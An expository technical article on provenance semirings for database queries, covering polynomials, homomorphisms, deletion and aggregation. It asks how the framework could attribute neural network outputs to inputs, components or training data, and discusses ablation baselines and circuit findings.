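# Provenance semirings as a basis for attributing neural network outputs

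## How databases trace a query answer to its source tuples

Data provenance is information about where a piece of data came from and which steps produced it. Database theory expresses the provenance of query answers algebraically. Each source row gets a symbol, the query carries these symbols along with the data, and every answer gets an expression that shows how the source rows combined to produce it. A neural network also builds its output from many sources, largely by multiplying and adding, which raises the question of whether the same algebra can show which inputs, internal components or training examples produced a given output.

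Whether provenance semirings can attribute neural network outputs depends on why they work for databases. They work there because of a few operations on tables and a short list of algebraic laws.

### Tables, tuples and three operations

A relational database stores its data in tables, or *relations*. A row is a *tuple*, a column is an *attribute*, and a *query* computes a new table from the stored ones. Three operations matter most. A *join* pairs tuples from two tables that agree on their shared columns and combines each pair into one longer tuple. A *union* combines the tuples of two tables with the same columns into one table. A *projection* keeps some columns and drops the rest, so tuples that differed only in dropped columns become the same tuple. Together with selection, which keeps the tuples that pass a test, and the renaming of columns, these operations make up the positive relational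 algebra. It is called "positive" because adding source data never removes an answer.

*The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance* (Tannen, 2017) gives an example in which one zoologist's notes list what cats eat (mice and rats) and another's list the colours of those animals (mice are gray or red, rats are gray). A third zoologist joins the two tables, drops the prey column, and concludes that cats eat something gray and something red. Each conclusion needs one tuple from each set of notes, so those two tuples are used *jointly*. "Gray" can be derived through either the mouse or the rat, so those two derivations are *alternatives*. If the second zoologist turns out to be unreliable about mice, "red" loses its support, but "gray" still follows from the tuples about rats. A plain log of which notes went into which conclusion would not be enough to work this out, because it would not distinguish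 joint use from alternative use.

### Annotations from a semiring

*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) compared several kinds of database that already computed with annotations on tuples. Incomplete databases attach a Boolean condition to each tuple, probabilistic databases attach an event, tables with duplicates attach a count, and data warehouses attach the set of source tuples that contributed to it. The calculations looked alike in that joins always combined annotations with one operation, while unions and projections combined them with another.

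All of these share the structure of a *commutative semiring*, which is a set K with an addition, a multiplication, and elements 0 and 1. Both operations are associative and commutative, and multiplication distributes over addition. Adding 0 or multiplying by 1 changes nothing, and multiplying by 0 gives 0. These are the usual laws of arithmetic, except that subtraction and division may not be possible. The natural numbers form a commutative semiring, as do the two truth values, with "or" as addition and "and" as multiplication.

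An annotated relation, or *K-relation*, is then a function that gives every possible tuple an element of K, with only finitely many tuples getting anything other than 0. A tuple with annotation 0 is absent. The operations act on the annotations as follows:

- **Union:** add the tuple's annotations in the two tables.
- **Projection:** add the annotations of all the tuples that collapse into the same shorter one.
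- **Join:** multiply the annotations of the two tuples that pair up.
- **Selection:** multiply by 1 if the tuple passes the test and by 0 if it fails.

Renaming a column does not change the annotations. When K is the set of truth values, these rules produce ordinary tables. When K is the set of natural numbers, they produce *bags*, or multisets, which are tables in which a tuple can occur several times. The query language SQL normally uses bags.

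A database can track provenance by giving each source tuple its own symbol, a *provenance token*, and computing with the symbols left unevaluated. Each answer's annotation is then a *provenance polynomial*, an expression in the tokens with natural-number coefficients. Addition records alternative use of the sources, and multiplication records joint use. N[X] is the semiring of all such polynomials over a set X of tokens.

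### The example with three tuples

Green and colleagues work with a table R of three tuples, tagged p, r and s.

| A | B | C | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | c | p |
| d | b | e | r |
| f | g | e | s |

Their query has little practical point, but it uses all three operations and it uses the same table several times:

π_AC( (π_AB R ⋈ π_BC R) ∪ (π_AC R ⋈ π_BC R) )

π stands for projection onto the named columns and ⋈ for join. The left half splits R into its AB pairs and BC pairs and joins those with the same B value. The right half joins the AC pairs to the BC pairs with the same C value. The union merges the two halves, and the outermost projection drops column B.

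The answer (d, e) comes from both sides of the query. On the left, the pairs (d, b) and (b, e) both have tag r, since both come from the second tuple. Joining them gives (d, b, e) with tag r·r = r². On the right, the pair (d, e) has tag r, and two BC pairs end in e: (b, e) with tag r and (g, e) with tag s. Joining (d, e) with each of them gives (d, b, e) with tag r² and (d, g, e) with tag rs. Applying the same steps to every tuple gives these annotations just before the last projection.

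| Tuple (A, B, C) | Left half | Right half | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b, c) | p² | p² | 2p² |
| (a, b, e) | pr | 0 | pr |
| (d, b, c) | pr | 0 | pr |
| (d, b, e) | r² | r² | 2r² |
| (d, g, e) | 0 | rs | rs |
| (f, b, e) | 0 | rs | rs |
| (f, g, e) | s² | s² | 2s² |

Dropping B makes (d, b, e) and (d, g, e) the same tuple, so their annotations add up to 2r² + rs. The two tuples that begin with f merge in the same way. The last two columns of the next table show how many times each answer tuple occurs when the source tuples occur 2, 5 and 1 times, and which source tuples contributed to it.

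| Answer (A, C) | Polynomial | Copies at p=2, r=5, s=1 | Contributing tuples |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, c) | 2p² | 8 | {p} |
| (a, e) | pr | 10 | {p, r} |
| (d, c) | pr | 10 | {p, r} |
| (d, e) | 2r² + rs | 55 | {r, s} |
| (f, e) | 2s² + rs | 7 | {r, s} |

The polynomial 2r² + rs means that the query derives (d, e) in three ways. Two of them use tuple r twice, and the third uses r and s once each. A coefficient counts the derivations that use the same tuples the same number of times, and an exponent counts how often one derivation uses a tuple. Each product of tokens (a *monomial*) is a self-contained explanation of the answer. *Evergreen* (2026), which presents a system for checking claims against data, uses monomials as alternative citations for a verdict.

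With the multiplicities r = 5 and s = 1, the polynomial gives 2·25 + 5·1 = 55. Running the query directly on the table with duplicates also gives 55 copies of (d, e), counted as 5·5 + 5·5 + 5·1.

### Other semirings, other questions

The same polynomial can be evaluated in semirings that don't involve counting. Each semiring has its own "plus" and "times", and a coefficient such as 2 means that a term occurs twice in the sum.

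| Semiring | Plus | Times | 0 and 1 | Values for r and s | Result for (d, e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | or | and | false, true | true, false | true |
| Counting | + | × | 0, 1 | 5, 1 | 55 |
| Viterbi | max | × | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Min-plus | min | + | ∞, 0 | 5, 1 | 6 |

The Boolean result indicates whether the answer exists. The Viterbi semiring multiplies confidence scores along each derivation and keeps the highest product, here max(0.25, 0.25, 0.05) = 0.25. The min-plus semiring, also known as tropical, adds costs along each derivation and keeps the lowest total, here min(10, 10, 6) = 6, because using r and s once each costs less than using r twice. Its "zero" is infinity, the cost of an absent tuple, and its "one" is a cost of 0.

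The Viterbi score of a query answer is not its probability. Suppose the second and third tuples in the same example are present independently with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1. Then (d, e) appears whenever the second tuple does, so its probability is 0.5. Its Viterbi score is half that because both r² terms multiply the confidence in r by itself. Getting the correct probability requires a Boolean expression, and finding the probability of that expression can take a lot of computation. Sen, Maniu and Senellart (2025) note in *ProvSQL* that the general problem is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary Boolean formula.

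Security clearances form another semiring, in which plus takes the lower of two clearances and times takes the higher. *Provenance and Probabilities in Relational Databases* (Senellart, 2017) gives the example of a query that asks which cities have at least two employees of an intelligence agency. Paris has three, whose records are confidential, top secret and restricted. Any two of these records are enough to put Paris in the answer, and seeing both requires the higher of their clearances. The pair with the lowest requirement is the confidential and restricted records, so a reader with confidential clearance can see that Paris is in the answer. The top-secret record appears in two of the polynomial's terms but doesn't change the clearance required.

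### What lineage loses

*Lineage* is the set of contributing tuples, shown in the last column of the answer table above. It is an older notion than the polynomial, takes fewer resources to track, and is enough for many purposes. But it is not enough to distinguish (d, e) from (f, e), which both have lineage {r, s} although they depend on those tuples differently. If s is wrong, (d, e) survives because two of its derivations use only r, but (f, e) does not, because all of its derivations use s. If r is wrong, the reverse is true.

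Green and colleagues call this set "why-provenance" and propose the name "how-provenance" for their polynomials. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, define why-provenance more finely, as a set of sets, one for each combination of tuples that suffices to derive the answer in the query as written. So (d, e) gets {{r}, {r, s}} and (f, e) gets {{s}, {r, s}}. This already distinguishes the two answers, but it doesn't record that a derivation used r twice or that there were two such derivations.

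Cheney and colleagues show that each less detailed form of provenance follows from the polynomial by a fixed rule, but that the polynomial cannot always be recovered from these forms. For 2r² + rs, ignoring coefficients leaves r² + rs, and ignoring exponents as well leaves r + rs, which is the why-provenance. Discarding any combination that contains a smaller sufficient one then leaves only r. Lineage merges all the tuples into {r, s}, so it includes s even though the answer does not need it.

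The 2007 paper presents lineage as a semiring in which both operations are set union and the empty set serves as both 0 and 1. This is not quite a semiring, because 0 times {r} is {r} rather than the required 0. Cheney and colleagues fix this with an extra element for "absent". Adding it to a set leaves the set unchanged, and multiplying any set by it gives "absent".

None of these semirings can capture *where-provenance*, which records the source table cell a value was copied from, because semiring annotations apply to whole tuples. Cheney and colleagues give two queries, the second of which only swaps the names of two columns that hold the same value. The queries' annotations agree in every semiring, but their where-provenance differs.

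### Why these laws and no others

Green and colleagues prove that annotated relations satisfy the identities database users expect if and only if the annotations form a commutative semiring. For example, the order of a union does not matter, joins distribute over unions, and selections and projections can move past one another.

Small tables show why the identities of relational algebra require annotations to obey the semiring laws. Take two tables that contain the same single tuple, annotated a in one and b in the other. Their union annotates the tuple a + b in one order and b + a in the other, so union is commutative for all tables only if addition is commutative for all annotations. By the same argument, joining a third table to the union requires multiplication to distribute over addition. A selection that rejects every tuple must return the empty table, which requires a·0 = 0. The identities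 matter in practice because a database system freely replaces a query plan with an equivalent one that runs faster, and a user's provenance should not change when the system reorders its joins.

In ordinary set-based tables, the union of a table with itself is the same table, and so is its join with itself. The list omits these two identities because, for annotations, they would require a + a = a and a·a = a, which fail for counts. As a result, queries that return the same tuples can give them different provenance. Suppose one query returns a table unchanged, and another joins each tuple to every tuple with the same first value and then discards the added columns. Both return the same tuples, but in an example of Cheney and colleagues, an answer with provenance t under the first query has t² + t·t′ under the second. Rewriting a query can therefore change its provenance polynomials, but not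 always. Suciu (2026), in *Provenance, Semirings, and K-Relations*, states that two queries agree in every commutative semiring exactly when they agree on the number of copies of each answer.

### Changing the annotations before or after the query

A *homomorphism* is a map from one semiring to another that preserves addition, multiplication, zero and one. Suppose a map h converts annotations of one kind into another, such as counts into truth values. One can apply h to the source table before running a query or to the answers afterwards. Green and colleagues' second result is that the two orders give the same result for every positive query if and only if h is a homomorphism.

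In one direction this is almost bookkeeping. A positive query computes its annotations with nothing except sums and products, so a map that respects sums and products can pass through the query one operation at a time. For the other direction, single-tuple tables do the work again. The union of two of them forces h(a + b) = h(a) + h(b), and a join forces the matching rule for products. (Zero follows from the empty table, and one from constant tuples, if the query language has them.)

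The map that sends a count to "true" when it is at least 1 is a homomorphism. With a threshold of 2 it is not, and converting counts before a query can give a different answer from converting them afterwards. For example, if two tables each contain the same tuple once, their union contains it twice. Converting after the union gives "true", but converting before it gives "false or false", which is "false".

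### One computation for every semiring

The third result combines the other two with a standard fact about polynomials. For any commutative semiring K and any assignment of values in K to the tokens, exactly one homomorphism from the polynomials N[X] to K agrees with that assignment. It evaluates each polynomial by substituting the assigned values for the tokens and computing the result in K. Algebraists therefore call N[X] the *free* commutative semiring on X, meaning that it satisfies the semiring laws and no further equations.

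A table with annotations in K can be copied so that each tuple has its own token instead. Evaluation replaces each token with the tuple's original annotation, which turns the copy back into the first table. Because evaluation is a homomorphism, it gives the same result before or after the query. The annotations of the answers in K are therefore their provenance polynomials, evaluated in K. Every semiring-annotation semantics *factors through* the polynomials in this way, which is why 2r² + rs could yield a truth value, a count, a confidence and a cost without running the query four times.

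Sen and colleagues describe ProvSQL, a PostgreSQL extension that computes provenance once in a general form and later evaluates it in whichever semiring the user supplies. On their benchmarks, with databases of several gigabytes, queries took about two to three times as long with provenance tracking as without it. ProvSQL stores provenance as a circuit, a network of plus and times gates in which many answers can refer to the same subexpression. As Senellart (2024) explains in *On the Impact of Provenance Semiring Theory*, a fully expanded polynomial can be exponentially long. For example, a product of n brackets of the form (x + y), each with its own pair of tokens, expands to 2ⁿ monomials.

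### Deletion by setting a token to zero

Provenance polynomials make it easy to find what a query would have returned without a certain source tuple. Because 0 marks an absent tuple, this only requires setting that tuple's token to 0. In the three-tuple example, setting s = 0 turns 2r² + rs into 2r², so (d, e) stays in the result with two derivations. Setting r = 0 makes the polynomial 0, so (d, e) disappears from the result.

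*Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen, 2011) uses a small table of employees as an example. Department d₁ has three employees, with tokens p₁, p₂ and p₃, and department d₂ has two, with tokens r₁ and r₂. The query that lists the departments gives d₁ the provenance p₁ + p₂ + p₃ and d₂ the provenance r₁ + r₂. Deleting the employees with tokens p₃ and r₂ leaves d₁ with p₁ + p₂ and d₂ with r₁. If the employee with token r₁ is also deleted, d₂ has provenance 0 and drops out of the answer.

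Setting a deleted tuple's token to 0 in the answers' provenance polynomials gives exactly what rerunning the query on the reduced table would give, including the new provenance of each answer. This works because setting one token to 0 and leaving the others unchanged is a homomorphism from polynomials to polynomials, and applying a homomorphism to the answers gives the same result as applying it to the input table and then running the query. More tuples can then be deleted the same way, in any order. The argument also holds for large deletions and for tuples that interact.

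The guarantee applies to the positive algebra, which has no difference operator. Difference returns the tuples of one table that do not occur in another, so deleting a source tuple can create an answer. Before the deletion, that answer is absent and has annotation 0, which contains no tokens to identify the tuple blocking it. One remedy adds a truncated subtraction to the semiring, but Senellart reports that multiplication then sometimes fails to distribute over it, and that N[X] loses its universal role. *Data Flow Control* (2026), a paper on data policies for AI agents, reports that there is still no universally accepted formulation for difference, recursion or windowing (computing over a sliding range of rows). Recursion is perhaps the least troublesome, since Green and colleagues handled it in 2007 by replacing polynomials with infinite series. Amsterdamer and colleagues prove that annotations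 on whole tuples cannot properly handle totals and averages, so they annotate the individual numbers, writing p₁⊗20 for a salary of 20 that comes from tuple p₁.

### The vocabulary of neural networks

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of *layers*, each of which turns one list into another. In a basic layer, every unit, or neuron, multiplies each incoming number by a *weight*, a number set during training, and adds up the products, usually plus a constant. This sum is the unit's *pre-activation*. A nonlinear function then turns it into the unit's output, or activation. One common function is *ReLU*, the rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

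*Softmax* takes the exponential of each score in a list and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so the results are positive and sum to one. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use softmax inside *attention heads*. For each position in a text, a head scores the positions it can draw on, converts the scores into weights with softmax, and outputs the weighted average of vectors computed from those positions.

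The *gradient* of an output is the list of its rates of change with respect to chosen quantities, such as the inputs or the weights, so it measures sensitivity to small changes in them. *Attribution* assigns responsibility for a model's output. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish attribution to input features, to training data and to internal components such as neurons, attention heads or layers, and argue that the three share most of their techniques. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the word only for splitting a single prediction into contributions from its input features, and distinguishes this from causal effect, which is how much the prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature. Most attribution scores, including all the gradient-based ones, can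 be interpreted causally only under assumptions about how the data arose, and those assumptions are rarely stated.

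## What provenance for a neural network would have to do

Provenance polynomials are useful in databases because of four properties: composition, substitution, deletion and rewriting. Provenance for a neural network would need a counterpart of each.

### Four requirements

In the table below, q is a query and R̄ is a source table in which every tuple has its own token. R is the same table with annotations from some other semiring, and v is the assignment that replaces each token with its tuple's annotation in R.

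| Requirement | For a query | For a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Each operator has a fixed rule that computes the annotations of its result from those of its inputs. | Each operation, such as a weighted sum or a softmax, has a fixed rule of this kind. |
| Substitution | Evaluating q(R̄) under v gives q(R). | Tracing with symbols and then substituting values gives the same result as tracing with those values from the start. |
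| Deletion | Setting a tuple's token to 0 in q(R̄) gives the result of q on the table without that tuple. | Setting an item's token to 0 in the annotated output gives the result of a rerun without that item. |
| Rewriting | If q and q′ are equivalent, then q(R̄) = q′(R̄) for every table. | If two networks compute the same function, their annotated outputs are the same for every input. |

Composition rules out the simplest approach to attribution, which is to treat the network as a black box, remove one item at a time and record how the output changes. Suppose removing an input lowers a value inside the network from 5 to 3, and removing that inner value lowers the output from 10 to 0. Unless the rest of the network is linear, these two measurements don't determine the output when the inner value is 3. Finding that output requires another run, and n items have 2ⁿ possible combinations. Provenance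 that supported both composition and deletion would replace all of these reruns with one traced run.

Substitution makes it possible to use one trace to answer several questions, just as 2r² + rs was used to find existence, counts, confidence and cost. For queries, substituting 0 for a tuple's variable also shows the effect of deleting that tuple, because 0 is the annotation of an absent tuple. For a neural network, deletion has to be a separate requirement, because 0 may not represent an absent pixel or neuron.

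The deletion requirement covers sets of items as well as single items, which matters when an output has alternative sources. In the employee table of Amsterdamer and colleagues, department d₁ has provenance p₁ + p₂ + p₃, so it stays in the answer if any one employee is deleted. In *Data Provenance*, Glavic (2021) distinguishes *counterfactual causes*, whose removal alone makes an answer disappear, from *actual causes*, whose removal does so once certain other tuples have been removed. All three employees are actual causes of d₁ but not counterfactual causes.

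Similarly, when researchers *ablate* an attention head in a language model by removing or replacing its output, other heads sometimes compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for such backup heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone identified the backups with a score between 0.60 and 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A ranking that took into account the ablation of other heads scored between 0.94 and 0.97.

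Even databases only partly meet the requirement that equivalent queries have the same provenance, which Glavic calls syntax independence. Polynomials meet it only for queries that agree on the number of copies of every answer. Joining a table to itself, for example, can change the polynomials without changing the set of answers. *Containment of Conjunctive Queries on Annotated Relations* (Green, 2011) shows that an algorithm can decide whether two queries built from selections, projections and joins are equivalent under polynomial annotations.

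Two networks are usually considered equivalent if they give the same output for every input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists *implementation invariance*, the requirement that equivalent networks receive the same attributions, among the axioms of its field. How far this requirement can hold depends on what the provenance tokens mark.

### Inputs, components and training examples

A token in a database marks a source tuple. In a network, it could mark any of three things, each suited to a different question. The questions below follow Zhang and colleagues' definitions of the three kinds of attribution.

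| Token marks | Question | Rerun without the item |
|---|---|---|
| An input, such as a pixel or a word | Which parts of this input led to this output? | Same model, altered input |
| A component, such as a neuron, an attention head or an edge (a connection between components) | Which parts of the model produced this output? | Same input, altered model |
| A training example | Which training data led the model to respond this way? | New training run, then the same input |

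An annotation could contain more than one kind of token. For example, a product of an input token and a head token would record that the input reached the output through that head.

Requiring equivalent networks to have the same provenance makes sense for input tokens but not, in general, for component tokens. Suppose one network doubles its input x with a single unit of weight 2, while another passes x through two units of weight 1 and adds the results. With an input token t, both networks can have the same annotated output, t⊗2x. With component tokens, one expression contains a single token c and the other contains c₁ and c₂, so they can't be equal. Glavic makes a similar exception for databases, because someone debugging a query needs provenance that refers to the query as written, even if an equivalent query would have different provenance.

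For training examples, the program to trace is the whole training procedure, which a later section covers. The absence of an example is easy to define because a training set is much like a table, from which a row can be deleted. *Leave-one-out* attribution drops one example and trains the model again. The difficulty is the amount of computation, since each example requires another training run.

### What replaces a missing input

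A query can still run on a table after a tuple is removed, but most networks cannot run on an image with a pixel removed, because the first layer expects a fixed number of values. Researchers therefore replace the pixel's value with another, which they call a *baseline*. For components of the network, they call the replacement the *ablation value*.

A model that computes the score 2x₁ + 3x₂ gives 16 when x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 2. Replacing an input x with a stand-in b lowers the score by the input's weight times (x − b). The table shows this drop for four common kinds of stand-in, with made-up averages.

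| Stand-in | Values for x₁, x₂ | Drop without x₁ | Drop without x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Average over all inputs | 4, 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Value from another input | 6, 1 | −2 | 3 |
| Average over inputs that share the remaining value | 5, 1 | 0 | 3 |

Depending on the calculation, x₁ matters more than x₂, matters less, has no effect, or lowers the score. The model is linear and all four calculations are correct. They differ only in what they compare the input with. In the last row, removing x₁ has no effect because x₁ is already 5, the average for inputs with x₂ = 2. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that this *conditional* approach agrees with drawing replacement values from the data regardless of the remaining values only when the features are independent.

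Provenance expressions can represent any fixed stand-in. With zero as the stand-in, the annotated score is t₁⊗10 + t₂⊗6, and setting t₁ = 0 leaves 6. With the overall averages as stand-ins, the score is 1⊗8 + t₁⊗2 + t₂⊗6, where 8 is the score of the stand-in input and the annotation 1 marks a part that is always present. The algebra gives no reason to prefer one expression to the other. The conditional approach doesn't fit this form, because its stand-ins depend on which inputs remain. Under that approach, removing both inputs leaves the average score of 8, a drop of 8, although the separate drops add up to only 3.

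A black pixel usually has the value 0 already, so replacing it with zero to represent its absence changes nothing, and the pixel gets no credit even if the model recognises an object by its dark outline. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) raises a related problem with medical images, where intensity has clinical meaning and an all-zero image may not correspond to any possible patient. It proposes using a clinically plausible image without the features of the disease as the baseline.

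In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of baseline matters for pixels. They tested more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, ResNet50, by replacing the pixels each method ranked highest and recording how quickly the classifier's score fell. The ranking of the methods changed with the baseline. The researchers also proved that this can happen with a linear model. Replacing pixels with zero favours methods that rank a pixel by its weight times its value, while adding random noise favours ranking by weight alone. In the example above, x₁ comes first by weight times value (10 against 6) and x₂ comes first by weight (3 against 2).

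Picard and colleagues found that none of the existing baselines they tested both removed the information in an image and kept the image similar to the model's training images. With most of these baselines, the classifier confidently predicted some class even when the baseline filled the entire image. They instead search for an image that brings the values entering the model's last layer to zero. The resulting image differs greatly from one model to another, so such a baseline depends on the model as well as the data.

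### What replaces a missing component

Attention heads raise the same problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that we have no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component's output. Alternatives include the component's average output, its output on a contrasting input, and a constant that minimizes the model's loss. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Setting the output to zero removes both parts, while setting it to the average removes only the variation. A head that adds the same vector to every input can therefore look essential when its output is set to zero and useless when it is set to the average.

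Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how such choices affect *circuits*, the sets of connections, or edges, that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. Three of the seven configurations they tried on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, differ only in the stand-in. Each cell gives the number of edges in the resulting circuit and its overlap with the median circuit from all seven configurations. Overlap is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either.

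| Stand-in | Choosing a later year | Completing with the right name | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 28; 1.000 | 7; 0.182 | 24; 0.960 |
| Average at the same position | 33; 0.298 | 6; 1.000 | 22; 0.808 |
| Value from a contrasting input | 16; 0.571 | 7; 0.182 | 25; 1.000 |

On the year task, the overall average gives the median circuit, so the other overlaps in that column are direct comparisons with it. An overlap of 0.571 between circuits of 28 and 16 edges means that the larger contains the smaller. Both disagree with the full model on about a fifth of inputs, so accuracy gives little reason to choose between them, but whether 12 edges count as part of the mechanism depends on the stand-in. The position-specific average gives a circuit that shares only 14 of its 33 edges with the median circuit and disagrees with the model on 41% of inputs.

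The name task shows even less overlap, but it is weaker evidence because all three of its circuits disagree with the full model on more than two thirds of inputs, so none explains the behaviour well. The verb circuits are just as inaccurate, although they overlap far more. All the circuits also rely on gradient-based estimates of each edge's effect rather than separate reruns of the model.

The choice of replacement value does not always affect the result. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating the heads responsible made the model return to ordinary addition on every test item, whether the replacement was zero, an average or a value specific to the input. Such agreement is good evidence that a finding doesn't depend on the replacement, but researchers can only discover it by testing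 several replacements.

Even the instruction "set this head to zero" can be carried out incorrectly. A transformer layer mixes the outputs of its heads in a final linear step. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared zeroing a head's values before this step with zeroing the same positions after it. The effects of the two procedures were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. Zeroing after the mixing step is the wrong procedure, because by then those positions contain contributions from every head.

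### When traced numbers control the computation

Choosing a stand-in would still not be enough to meet the deletion requirement. In the framework of Green and colleagues, annotations are kept separate from the data, and selection conditions depend only on the data. A selection for salaries above 12 multiplies a tuple's annotation by 1 if its salary is above 12 and by 0 otherwise. Deleting another tuple cannot change that salary, so the condition has the same outcome when the query is rerun after the deletion. This is partly why setting a deleted tuple's token to zero gives the right answer.

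In a network, the values being traced also control later computation. For example, a rule might output x₂ if x₁ is greater than 3, and 0 otherwise. With x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 2, the output is 2. If the condition uses only the values and ignores their annotations, as a selection does, the annotated output is t₂⊗2, which doesn't contain t₁. Setting t₁ = 0 therefore leaves the output at 2, but rerunning the rule with x₁ = 0 gives 0. ReLU applies a condition of this kind, and softmax turns traced scores into weights for later sums.

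Suciu describes a different reading of annotated relations, in which the query computes the semiring value itself instead of an annotated answer. A matrix is then a table of positions annotated with numbers. This reading removes the separation between data and annotation for calculations that only add and multiply, but a semiring has no operation for testing whether a number is greater than 3.

The same difficulty arises in databases when a query compares totals. A condition such as [p₁⊗20 = p₂⊗10 + p₃⊗15] has no truth value until the tokens have values. If each tuple occurs once, the condition is false, because 20 does not equal 25, but if the tuples with tokens p₁ and p₃ occur twice, both sides equal 40 and it is true. Amsterdamer and colleagues keep the whole comparison in the provenance as a new token and resolve it later. This preserves exactness, and the expression stays polynomial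 in the size of the database. But finding the effect of a deletion then requires redoing the comparisons, so in a network that makes one at every unit, this method would save little computation over a rerun.

Experiments on language models sometimes hold the conditions fixed instead. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes two ways to ablate an attention head. Full ablation sets the head's output to zero and lets all later layers recompute their attention weights. *Pattern-preserving* ablation removes the head but reuses the attention weights recorded from a run of the intact model. The two methods gave similar results in that study, so the recorded weights were a reasonable approximation there. The deletion requirement is stricter because it is met only by the exact result of full ablation, including every change in the later attention weights.

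## Why linear layers can be traced exactly

A linear layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the products. It has no conditional steps, so it performs the same calculation whatever the input values are. However, annotations on whole tuples cannot trace the addition of numbers. Database researchers had this problem with SQL totals and solved it by annotating the values themselves, which also works for linear layers.

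### Why totals need annotated values

In the employee table used earlier, department d₁ has salaries of 20, 10 and 15, with tokens p₁, p₂ and p₃. A query that totals the salaries returns one tuple containing 45. Deleting the third employee should change 45 to 30, but an annotation on a whole tuple can only keep the tuple, remove it or change its number of copies, not change the value inside it.

Amsterdamer and colleagues prove that no way of annotating tuples can meet two requirements for aggregation: the method must give ordinary totals when the annotations are counts, and applying a homomorphism before the query must give the same result as applying it afterwards. They write out the proof for MAX, and the proof for SUM is just as short. Take a table with the numbers 10 and 20, annotated x and y. In the result, the tuple containing the total 10 is annotated with some polynomial P(x, y).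 With x = 1 and y = 0, the total is 10, so P(1, 0) = 1. With x = y = 1, the total is 30, so 10 is no longer an answer and P(1, 1) = 0. But P has natural-number coefficients, so raising y from 0 to 1 cannot lower its value, and therefore no such P exists.

Allowing subtraction removes the contradiction. The total 30 can then have the annotation p₁p₂(1 − p₃), which equals 1 only when the first two employees are present and the third is absent. But the result needs a separate tuple for every possible total: seven for three employees, and up to 2ⁿ − 1 for n employees.

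Amsterdamer and colleagues instead annotate the numbers. The total becomes a single value,

p₁⊗20 + p₂⊗10 + p₃⊗15,

whose length grows only in proportion to the number of salaries. If the three tuples occur 2, 3 and 1 times, it gives 2·20 + 3·10 + 1·15 = 85. Setting p₃ = 0 and the other tokens to 1 gives 30.

### What p⊗20 means

Multiplying a token by a salary has no meaning until someone defines it. The definition starts with a *commutative monoid*, which is a set with one associative and commutative addition and a zero. The real numbers with ordinary addition are an example. A *semimodule* over a semiring K is a commutative monoid W whose elements one can also multiply by elements of K. It resembles a vector space, but without guaranteed subtraction or division. For all k and k′ in K and all w and w′ in W, the multiplication ∗ must satisfy these laws:

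- k∗(w + w′) = k∗w + k∗w′, and k∗0 = 0
- (k + k′)∗w = k∗w + k′∗w, and 0∗w = 0
- (k·k′)∗w = k∗(k′∗w), and 1∗w = w

Salaries do not form a semimodule over the provenance polynomials, because p₁∗20 is not a number. The *tensor product* K⊗M adds the missing elements to a monoid M. It is constructed in four steps.

1. Write each pair of an annotation k and a value m as k⊗m.
2. Form all finite sums of such pairs, ignoring order but keeping repetitions.
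3. Treat two sums as equal if one becomes the other under the rules (k + k′)⊗m = k⊗m + k′⊗m and k⊗(m + m′) = k⊗m + k⊗m′, with 0⊗m and k⊗0 both equal to zero.
4. Define multiplication by an annotation as k∗(k′⊗m) = (k·k′)⊗m.

An ordinary number m corresponds to 1⊗m. The rules also turn counts back into numbers. For example, 2⊗30 = (1 + 1)⊗30 = 1⊗30 + 1⊗30 = 1⊗60.

When K is the semiring of provenance polynomials and M is the real numbers, every annotated value is a polynomial in the tokens with real coefficients, because the rules allow terms with the same monomial to be combined. For instance, p⊗6 + pq⊗(−2) is another way to write 6p − 2pq. Two annotated values are equal exactly when every monomial has the same coefficient in both.

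A homomorphism h between semirings extends to annotated values by replacing each k⊗m with h(k)⊗m. Amsterdamer and colleagues prove that applying a map in this way before or after a query that ends in a total gives the same result if and only if the map is a semiring homomorphism. Setting a token to zero is such a homomorphism, so deletion works for totals as it does for tuples.

Some semirings can't annotate sums usefully. With truth values, true⊗4 = true⊗2 + true⊗2 = (true or true)⊗2 = true⊗2, so the numbers 4 and 2 become indistinguishable. Security clearances have the same problem, because adding a clearance to itself also leaves it unchanged. Amsterdamer and colleagues show that ordinary numbers stay distinct whenever the semiring K has a homomorphism to the natural numbers. Provenance polynomials have one, which sets every token to 1. For clearances, the researchers build a semiring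 that also keeps counts. In one of their examples, the total is T⊗30 + S⊗40, so a reader with top-secret clearance (T) gets 70 and a reader with secret clearance (S) gets 40.

### From totals to matrices

A layer of a network multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights. Yan, Tannen and Ives (2016), in *Fine-grained Provenance for Linear Algebra Operators*, extended annotated values to matrices and applied them to matrix inversion and the analysis of graphs. Their structure needs a multiplication of annotated objects as well as an addition. *PrIU* (2020), which uses the method to update regression models after someone deletes training data, states the central rule:

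(p₁∗A₁)(p₂∗A₂) = (p₁·p₂)∗(A₁A₂).

The matrices multiply as usual, and their annotations also multiply because the product uses both matrices jointly. Annotated matrices otherwise follow the laws of ordinary matrix algebra.

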